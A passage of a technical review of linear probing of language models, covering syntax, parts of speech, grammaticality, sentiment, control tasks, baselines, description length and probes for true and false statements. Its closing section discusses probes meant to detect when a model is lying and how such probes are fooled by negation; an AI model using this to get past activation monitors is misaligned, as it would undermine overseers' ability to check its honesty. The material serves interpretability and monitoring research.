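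An average score of about 80% does not show which edges the probe misses. One early worry was that the probe relied on meaning. If "cat" and "slept" often appear together, a probe could link them without using grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested this with nonsense sentences that have normal syntax. Two kinds of probe did worse on these sentences for every model tried, and the UUAS of one kind fell by an average of 15.4 points. They still beat the baselines in most cases, but with BERT, one probe's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%.

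Later work suggests that word order is a bigger problem. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one property at a time. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of only three words. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", and most of the resulting trees were wrong. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the probe did about as well as raw activations with no fitted matrix.

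A word's predictability in context made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with the results on nonsense sentences. The two results may be compatible, since a rare but sensible word disrupts a sentence much less than a complete lack of meaning does. The failures on long links also have several possible explanations. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training data join adjacent words, so the probe may have learned to prefer short ones. The models might also encode syntax nonlinearly, in a form that no linear map can recover, or might not encode these links reliably.

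Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, break the score down by grammatical relation. In all five of their models, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. Passive auxiliaries ("was" in "was eaten") are among the easiest relations and adverbial clauses ("because I forgot them") among the hardest, even though the two are about equally common in the corpus. Distance explains much of this, but the variety of the head words also matters. Accuracy is higher for indirect objects, which mostly depend on a small family of verbs such as "give", than for direct objects. Vigneaux and colleagues suspect that attention is less able to connect a word to its head when the possible heads have very different vectors. None of these patterns appeared in a model trained on sentences with scrambled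 word order, so word co-occurrence alone probably doesn't explain them.

Their largest model, GPT-J-6B, dates from 2021, and the probes can only recover the kind of tree they were fitted on. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looks instead for the "phases" into which one branch of Chomsky's theory divides a sentence. It fits structural probes on ordinary dependency trees and compares the predicted distances for word pairs in different constructions. The construction has a modest effect, shifting the distance by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 from a baseline of 2 to 3.

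### Parts of speech and the order of the layers

Parts of speech are much easier to decode than syntax trees. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, got 95.6% accuracy over 17 parts of speech in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, about 33 points more than the same kind of probe got with random labels. To test whether the categories are independent, they took the average activation of words the probe had classified as auxiliary verbs ("has", "will"), subtracted it from the activations of ordinary verbs, and ran the probe again. Its accuracy on verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average verb from the auxiliaries lowered accuracy by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors changed little. The information the probe uses to identify verbs therefore overlaps heavily with what it uses to identify auxiliaries, so a researcher who removes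 one category may damage another.

Edge probing uses a common format for many such tasks. The probe receives one or two spans of text, pools the activations in each span into one vector, and predicts a label with a small neural network. For part of speech, the input is one word. For a dependency, it is a word and its head. For coreference, it is two expressions, such as "the senator" and "she", and the label is whether they refer to the same person. Because the researcher supplies the spans, the probe only classifies the relation, whereas a structural probe has to predict which words are related.

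Tenney, Das and Pavlick used edge probing to compare BERT's layers in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They fitted a series of probes, the first with access to only the lowest layer and each later one with access to one more, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" for a task is

Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

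Suppose layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 2 adds 5 and layer 6 adds 5. The expected layer is (10 + 10 + 30)/20 = 2.5. Part of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by syntax, then semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language-processing software ran its steps in the same order, which explains the paper's title.

The calculation does not fully support the idea that BERT works through a sentence in stages, although the result became popular partly because it suggests this. In the example, nothing special happens at layer 2.5. Most cases are settled immediately and a few hard ones are not settled until layer 6, so a task can be assigned a higher layer just because it includes more hard cases. The findings on distance make this a serious concern, because expressions that refer to the same person are often far apart, while a word's part of speech usually depends on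 its neighbours.

Starace and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that this order does not necessarily carry over to multilingual models. In their own experiments, the best setting for both part-of-speech and dependency labels used layer 3 of 12 in RoBERTa. In XLM-R, its multilingual counterpart, the best setting used layer 9 for both tasks in English, but layer 12 for part of speech and layer 9 for dependencies in Greek. This is weak evidence against the order, because they tried only five layers and chose the best setting partly by how much accuracy fell when they subtracted a category's average. Still, a developer should not assume that syntax is in the lower layers of a new model, since Hewitt and Manning's best trees came from slightly above the middle of BERT.

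### Grammaticality and probability

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on more than grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake and only ordinary words, so it may well be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations separate how grammatical a sentence is from how usual it is better than the probability does.

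The researchers took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then fitted a logistic regression on the activation at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The six models were base versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers chose the best layers using only the artificial data, and these layers were between 31% and 63% of the way up the model.

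The tests used sentences that people had written or designed to study grammar. BLiMP consists of pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym label sentences individually. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence intervals were:

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy within pairs | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, AUROC over all sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
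| CoLA, AUROC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probability is an average per token, so longer sentences are not automatically less probable. It does much better within pairs than over all sentences because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so the effects of rare words and odd topics cancel out. The probe's performance drops less when there is no matching sentence to compare with. However, probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models on pairs that test reflexives like "themselves" or the omission of repeated words.

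The comparison also slightly favors the probe, which was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the probability method used no labels. A bigger concern is that damaged sentences are usually nonsensical as well as ungrammatical, so the probe might be detecting nonsense. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than probability on these pairs, as one would hope if it detects grammar.

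Probe scores also correlate only weakly to moderately with probabilities, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test. The activations do contain information about probability, since a regression on them explained 51% to 73% of the variance in probability. But adding probability as an input to the probe brought no consistent improvement.

The probe was trained only on English sentences, but it also works in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, and there was no gain in Japanese. A probe that had only learned what damaged English looks like should not transfer to Russian at all, so this suggests that these models have a fairly general representation of whether a sentence is well formed. However, an AUROC of 0.65 is far too low for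 a usable grammar checker.

### Subjects, verbs and objects

"The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so adding up one vector for each word would give both sentences the same representation. To distinguish them, a model has to store each word's grammatical role, and a probe should be able to recover which noun is the subject.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models do this with tensor product representations, an idea from the 1990s. Each word (a "filler") has a vector f, each grammatical position (a "role") has a vector r, and the sentence is the sum of their outer products:

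E = f_actor r_subjectᵀ + f_see r_verbᵀ + f_chef r_objectᵀ.

If we leave out the verb and set f_actor = (2, 1), f_chef = (0, 3), r_subject = (1, 0) and r_object = (0, 1), the result is a table with columns (2, 1) and (0, 3). Multiplying it by (1, 0) returns the first column, which is the vector for "actor", so the actor is the subject. Swapping the two nouns swaps the columns, whereas adding the word vectors without the role vectors would give (2, 4) either way. If the role vectors are not perpendicular, each role still has an "unbinding" vector u, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with the others, as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the rest.

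Zhang and McCoy assume that the activation is a linear transformation of this table, h = W vec(E) + b, where vec(E) is the table written as one long vector. They fit the fillers, the roles, W and b so that h matches the model's real activations. They can then derive a probe for the subject, which approximately inverts W, multiplies by the subject's unbinding vector, and compares the result with each filler. These steps are all linear, so they form a linear probe that was never trained as a classifier.

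Their sentences all have the form "the [occupation] will [verb] the [occupation]", with 29,645 combinations of 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They used three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and three models that turn whole sentences into vectors for search. The constructed probes were mostly almost as accurate as ordinary trained ones. For EmbeddingGemma, one of the search models, both kinds identified subject, verb and object at least 99.8% of the time. But for ModernBERT, the constructed probe for the subject reached 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%.

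The subject and object probes share one set of word vectors, so the representation of "actor" as a subject is systematically related to that of "actor" as an object. This is more interesting than the high accuracy, which is unsurprising with sentences this simple. Zhang and McCoy also report that the fitted formula generalises to combinations of word and role held out of training. We would not expect this if the model stored "actor as subject" as an isolated fact.

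The evidence has two gaps. The formula explained only 64% to 74% of the variance in the language models' activations, compared with at least 90% in the search models. Also, the subject is always the second word in the probing sentences, so "subject" could just mean "second word". A sentence such as "tomorrow the actor will see the chef", whose subject is the third word, would separate the two. "Subject" could also just mean "the one who acts". A passive such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would test that, because the chef is its subject but the actor does the seeing. Zhang and McCoy use passives when they intervene on the models, but not in these probing tests.

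### Sentiment

The sentiment of a review can be a single number rather than a tree or a set of roles, so one direction could be enough to represent it. Tigges, Hollinsworth, Geiger and Nanda looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and other models of that period in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote short film reviews from a template, changing only words such as "fantastic" or "terrible", and collected the activations. Several methods, including logistic regression, the difference of means, and finding clusters or the main direction of variation without labels, produced similar directions, with positive words at one end and negative words at the other.

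The direction also generalized from templates to real film reviews, and removing it from a model's activations eliminated about three-quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying them. The models represented sentiment at emotional words and also aggregated it at commas and other positions with no sentiment of their own, where it was available for processing later text. A probe that reads only the adjectives would miss the sentiment at those other positions.

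The claim that sentiment lies along a single direction looks too simple for newer models. Linear probes still work very well. But on Sadeghi and Becker's data, difference of means did much worse than regularised LDA, while on the film templates, where only one word changes, the choice of method hardly mattered. A model's "sentiment direction" therefore depends partly on the texts and the method used to find it.

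It may also be too broad for practical use. Klein's probes for opinions of the service also responded to opinions of the food, so they may mostly have detected general praise or complaint, which would not tell a company what its customers dislike.

Suppose a developer's support model answers furious customers cheerfully, and a sentiment probe works well at the last token of their messages. The activations there evidently carry information about the anger, so the model probably didn't fail to detect it, and the developer can look at later processing or at which replies the training rewarded. The probe's score alone doesn't show which of these caused the problem, because the model may never use the direction that the probe reads. Nor does it show that the model divides messages into positive and negative as the annotators did. Likewise, a syntax probe's score doesn't show that the model analyzes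 sentences as the annotators did. Linguists disagree about whether "by" or "cat" is the head of "by the cat", and Hewitt and Manning chose to predict distances partly so that their probe would depend less on such decisions.

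## Checking whether the representation or the probe does the work

A part-of-speech probe can tag most words correctly without using any grammatical information from the model. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation can memorise its usual tag from the training labels. The score would then depend mostly on how much the probe can memorise. Words in the input can also predict the label, for instance if most of the harmful requests in a dataset contain "bomb" or "hack". Several checks address these problems, but they sometimes give conflicting results for the same probe.

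### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by training it to predict random part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so if "cat" was tagged as a preposition, it kept that tag in every sentence of the training and test data. The random tags were about as frequent as the real ones. A language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and recalling its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

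Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so most of the extra capacity went into memorisation. A hidden layer of 10 units was nearly as good on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off parts of the probe at random during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but at a typical setting it lowered the large probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

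The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe did this less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detects the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combines them itself. If so, its output reflects a rule that the model may not contain.

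A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real labels, but it may not have. Choosing between probes is harder when the more accurate one is less selective. Hewitt and Liang also fitted probes to predict each word's head. For the control version, they randomly chose whether each word in the vocabulary would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on random ones, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. The extra 3.3 points on real heads may come from syntactic information that the bilinear probe cannot read, or from the hidden-layer probe's own learning.

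Two layers with similar accuracy also differed in selectivity. A linear probe got 96.6% of the real tags right on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely on something closer to part of speech.

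If that is right, accuracy on the random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this reverses the ranking of probes. Their method has no separate classifier. They append the word in question to the sentence, put a series of learned vectors in front, and let GPT-2 itself predict the label. Training adjusts only the vectors in front. They compared this with two ordinary probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

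| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but its accuracy on the random network suggests that it learns the least, because it barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. To find out why, Li and colleagues repeated the control task on the random network. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting and from 69.6% to 45.7% for the multilayer probe. The control task therefore measures more than the probe's capacity, because a trained model makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

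A low score on a random network doesn't prove that prompting can't learn a task by itself, because prompting works by steering the model's own computation and a random network has no useful computation to steer. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Selectivity is safest for comparing similar probes on the same activations, such as probes with different hidden layer sizes.

Control tasks also depend on inputs that recur, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. A probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it when the word appears again in the test set, but a film review appears only once, so memorising its random label doesn't help with other reviews. Every probe would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would just be the ordinary score minus chance. The solution is to look for something else that recurs and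 might predict the label.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) checked whether position in the text could explain a probe's score. They stored the activation at every token of a model's written reasoning, inserted each one into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether that answer was correct. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so part of a probe's score could come from detecting position.

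They therefore fitted the same probes to two altered sets of labels. In the first set, each position has one random label, so the 12th token might be positive in every text. The probes for Llama reached an AUROC of 0.615 on these labels, which shows that they can recover position to some extent. The second set shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 20% of the activations at the 12th token were labelled successes, 20% still are, but which ones is random. A probe can then use only the success rate at each position, which gave an AUROC of 0.552. Subtracting this from the 0.836 reached on the real labels leaves a selectivity of 0.284, measured here in AUROC instead of accuracy.

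The shuffled labels are the better control because they keep the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes outperformed this control, although one for Qwen did so by only 0.042. But this result rules out only position as an explanation. Some questions may have many more successful activations than others, and a probe that could identify those questions would also outperform the control. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that.

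### Untrained networks and word vectors

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example with a copy of BERT whose weights were all random. A simple probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a review's average vector still depends on its words. The probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" counts against a film, much as a classifier based on word counts would.

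The paper proposes testing a trained model against many random copies. If B random copies go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 copies matches the trained model, p = 1/101 ≈ 0.01. If seven do, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08. Twenty copies are the fewest that can give p < 0.05, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

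With 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. At the usual 5% threshold, that means at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

The experiment shows that accuracy well above 50% on film reviews is weak evidence that training produced anything. BERT may still have a representation of sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and might have been significant with more sentences. Averaging over all tokens also favours the random networks, because it adds up information about individual words, which is all those networks provide.

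It also matters which weights are random. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), which predicts the genre of a passage from the activations of Mistral-7B, uses a control in which all of the model's parameters are random. This tests whether training contributed anything at all. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Their comparison shows what the model learned about context. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the same kind of probe on the word vectors alone, on a random first layer, and on the trained first layer:

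| Task | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

The coreference score is 92.9%, but the word vectors alone give 89.9%. For relations between nouns, such as a healer and the herbs they use, the trained layer adds 19.4 points, but the random layer adds 13.3 just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. The evidence that training matters is strongest for phrases and semantic roles, where the random layer accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

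### Classifiers that see only the text

A researcher can also leave out the network and predict the label directly from the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It compares classifiers that use four kinds of input: single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length in characters. The classifiers use the same training and test splits as the probe, and the best one, which uses character sequences, is the baseline.

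A length baseline needs no fitting, because length can be used directly as the score. If a random unsafe prompt is longer than a random safe one 70% of the time, length has an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe with 0.75 adds little. A length baseline is also useful for probes that predict whether a model's code is correct, since longer programs may fail more often.

The right baseline depends on which simple features of the text could reveal the label. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether a model's activations contain information about who wrote a text. Writers differ in superficial habits, so its baselines include 14 statistics such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary variety, along with word and character sequences and a probe on the averaged input word vectors. The baseline also has to be strong. The word classifier in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*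 was the best of several designs, so the activation probe's lead over it is stronger evidence than a lead over the first design would have been.

How to interpret the comparison between a probe and a text-only classifier depends on the label. If the label is whether a review contains "not", a word classifier is perfect by construction, so a tie doesn't count against the probe. For true and false statements about capital cities, the text-only score should be close to 0.5, and a much higher score means that the dataset has a flaw. If the label is whether the model will answer correctly, the text-only score shows how well one can predict this by recognising difficult questions. A probe that scores no higher gives no evidence that the activations contain information about what this particular model knows.

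If the probe and the text classifier perform equally well, the probe may rely on the same cues as the classifier, or it may use a real representation of harm in a dataset where vocabulary happens to be enough to predict the labels. The examples that the text classifier gets wrong can help distinguish these cases, because a probe that relied on the same words would tend to get them wrong too.

### Description length

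Suppose two probes, trained on different representations, both reach 95% accuracy, one after 100 training examples and the other after 50,000. Voita and Titov argue that the first representation has a much clearer structure, and that accuracy does not show this difference. They measure it by treating probing as a form of compression.

Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p = 0.5, 0.15 bits when p = 0.9, and 3.3 bits when p = 0.1. A good probe makes the message short, but Bob doesn't have the probe, and sending him all of its weights would take many bits.

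The online code avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then each fit the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and use it to encode the second block. They refit it on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

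where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe fitted on the first tᵢ labels.

Here is an example with 1,000 binary labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The same kind of probe learns quickly from representation A and slowly from representation B:

| Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
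| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | **330** | | **430** |

Without a probe, the message would take 1,000 bits. Both probes end at 0.2 bits per label, so comparing the finished probes would show no difference. The extra 100 bits for B come entirely from the second and third blocks, where its probe had not yet learned the pattern.

Voita and Titov applied this code-length measure to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But encoding the real tags took 173 kilobits and encoding the random ones took 302, because the probe needed far more data to memorise an arbitrary list. They tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but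 the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Code length also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, the random layer in the earlier table was only about two points less accurate than the trained one, but its code was about 50% longer (294 kilobits, compared with 192).

Their second method, the variational code, does count the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and it removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The online code is easier to use because it only requires fitting an ordinary probe several times.

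A short code shows that the label is easy to learn from the activations, but not why. For example, the code will be short if the length of the text predicts the label. Description length therefore doesn't replace the text-only baseline, though one can compute it for the baseline too. Code lengths also depend on the number of labels, the block sizes and the probe, so they are only comparable when these are the same.

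### The information-theoretic objection

Control tasks and description length both favour probes that find the label easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the idea behind this preference. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R has about a label T, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, in bits per label, can never be lower. This gives

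I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's expected loss).

Suppose a label is positive half of the time, so its entropy H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits, the representation holds at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a multilayer probe has a loss of 0.25 bits, the representation holds at least 0.75 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter, so choosing the linear probe would only make us underestimate the information. By this argument, we should use whichever probe has the lowest loss on new data, which may still be the linear one if there are few training examples.

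On this view, a probe that extracts linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task. A probe that recognises "the" and recalls that it is a determiner has used information that the activation contains, namely which word it is. Hewitt and Liang would object that the probe got its list of tags from the training labels, but the paper answers that every probe does.

To put the result in perspective, the paper uses control functions instead of control tasks. A control function c removes some information from the activation, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word. The gain is then

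I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

which is the information that the context adds. With BERT, the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all of them, but BERT held at most 12% more information than the control. Most of what a part-of-speech probe reads is therefore the word itself. Belinkov cites later work that found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity, in theory and in experiments, so the two sides disagree less about practice than about what a probe measures.

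The argument also implies that if different sentences get different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself. Every layer then has the same mutual information with the label, and so does every layer of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The paper accepts this and doubts that probing for linguistic properties is well founded, although it also says that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

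One such definition is predictive 𝒱-information, which researchers proposed at about the same time. It limits the calculation to a chosen family of predictors 𝒱, such as all linear probes:

I_𝒱(R → T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R).

Here H_𝒱(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can achieve from R, and H_𝒱(T) is the lowest that any can achieve without R. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R) is ordinary mutual information.

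Suppose again that a label applies when exactly one of two features is present, and that each feature is present half of the time, independently of the other. The two features together determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But the best a linear probe can do is predict a probability of 0.5 every time, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. If the next layer computes a third feature that is present exactly when the label applies, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

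Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. This matches Alain and Bengio's finding that image categories become easier to read in deeper layers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematical problem with a unique answer already contains all the information about that answer. The question "What is 37 × 48?" determines the answer 1,776, but we still credit a model for computing it.

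The reply based on usable information is convincing for most purposes, but it makes the result depend on the family of predictors, so the researcher should choose a family that suits the purpose of the study. Someone who plans to run a linear monitor needs to know what linear probes can use, while someone who wants to show that a model has removed private information should try the strongest probe available. Conditional probing, a related method, measures how much a representation adds when the predictor already has a baseline such as the word vectors. Another account, which is Bayesian, concerns what a learner with given prior beliefs and limited data could extract.

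Mao and colleagues note that in most of these approaches the probe still receives correct labels, so it may learn the task from them. They instead train the language model itself with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, and measure how much it improves. In some runs, a model's score on arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Because the model is no longer frozen, this method measures what further training can bring out rather than what the current activations contain.

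### Which check answers which doubt

| Doubt | Check | Result that confirms the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The probe could have memorised the labels | Fit it to random labels for whatever recurs, such as words or positions | It does nearly as well as on the real labels |
| An untrained network would give the same score | Repeat the analysis on at least 20 random copies | Several copies match the trained model |
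| The words are enough and context adds nothing | Fit the probe to the word vectors | The score hardly drops |
| The dataset's wording or length gives the label away | Fit a text-only classifier on the same splits | It comes close to the probe |
| Two representations tie on accuracy, but one is harder to learn from | Compare description lengths | One code is much longer |
| The probe is too weak to find the label | Fit a stronger probe and compare losses on new data | The loss falls clearly |

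The text-only classifier is the check to run first, because it can reveal a flawed dataset before anyone runs the model to collect activations. The random-label and description-length checks only require fitting more probes on stored activations. The random copies of the model take the most computing time, since each one has to process every text, but they don't need any training.

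## Truth, lies and the properties mistaken for them

A probe can pass all of those checks and still not measure the property it is named after. If every true statement in a dataset is widely believed and every false one is not, tests with random labels and untrained networks cannot show whether the probe detects truth or popular belief, because truth and popular belief predict the labels equally well. Truth coincides with more such properties than most labels do. A language model's true answer is usually also the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, the one its instructions call for, and the one its usual assistant persona would give.

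### Probes for true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained and tested a classifier on about 6,000 true and false statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat," from six topics. The classifier was a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it took activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B as input. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic.

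Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this classifier for LLaMA-30B and got between 69% and 97% of statements right on new topics. At the last layer, it was right on 83% of scientific facts but only 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Across two topics and three layers, five of six results on negations were worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

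A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so the results below that need an explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer one with two directions instead of one:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while t_P does so with opposite signs. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements will find roughly w = t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

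2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.5, the gap is −2.5, and the probe tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true. Fitting the probe on both affirmative and negated statements favours t_G. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements serve the same purpose. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

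### Searching for truth without labels

People's labels are least reliable on the questions where a truth probe would be most useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

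(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would add 0.25 to the loss. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 add almost nothing. The loss therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model itself is uncertain.

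CCS often exceeded 80% accuracy in the original experiments, but it reached only 62% on GPT-J, the only model tested of the type that now dominates. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA-30B, the loss at the last layer was only 0.009, yet the accuracy was 55%. The probe had learned to detect negation, giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. Exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation, so detecting negation minimises the loss as well as detecting truth would. Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each group to remove this cue, but the subtraction didn't work here.

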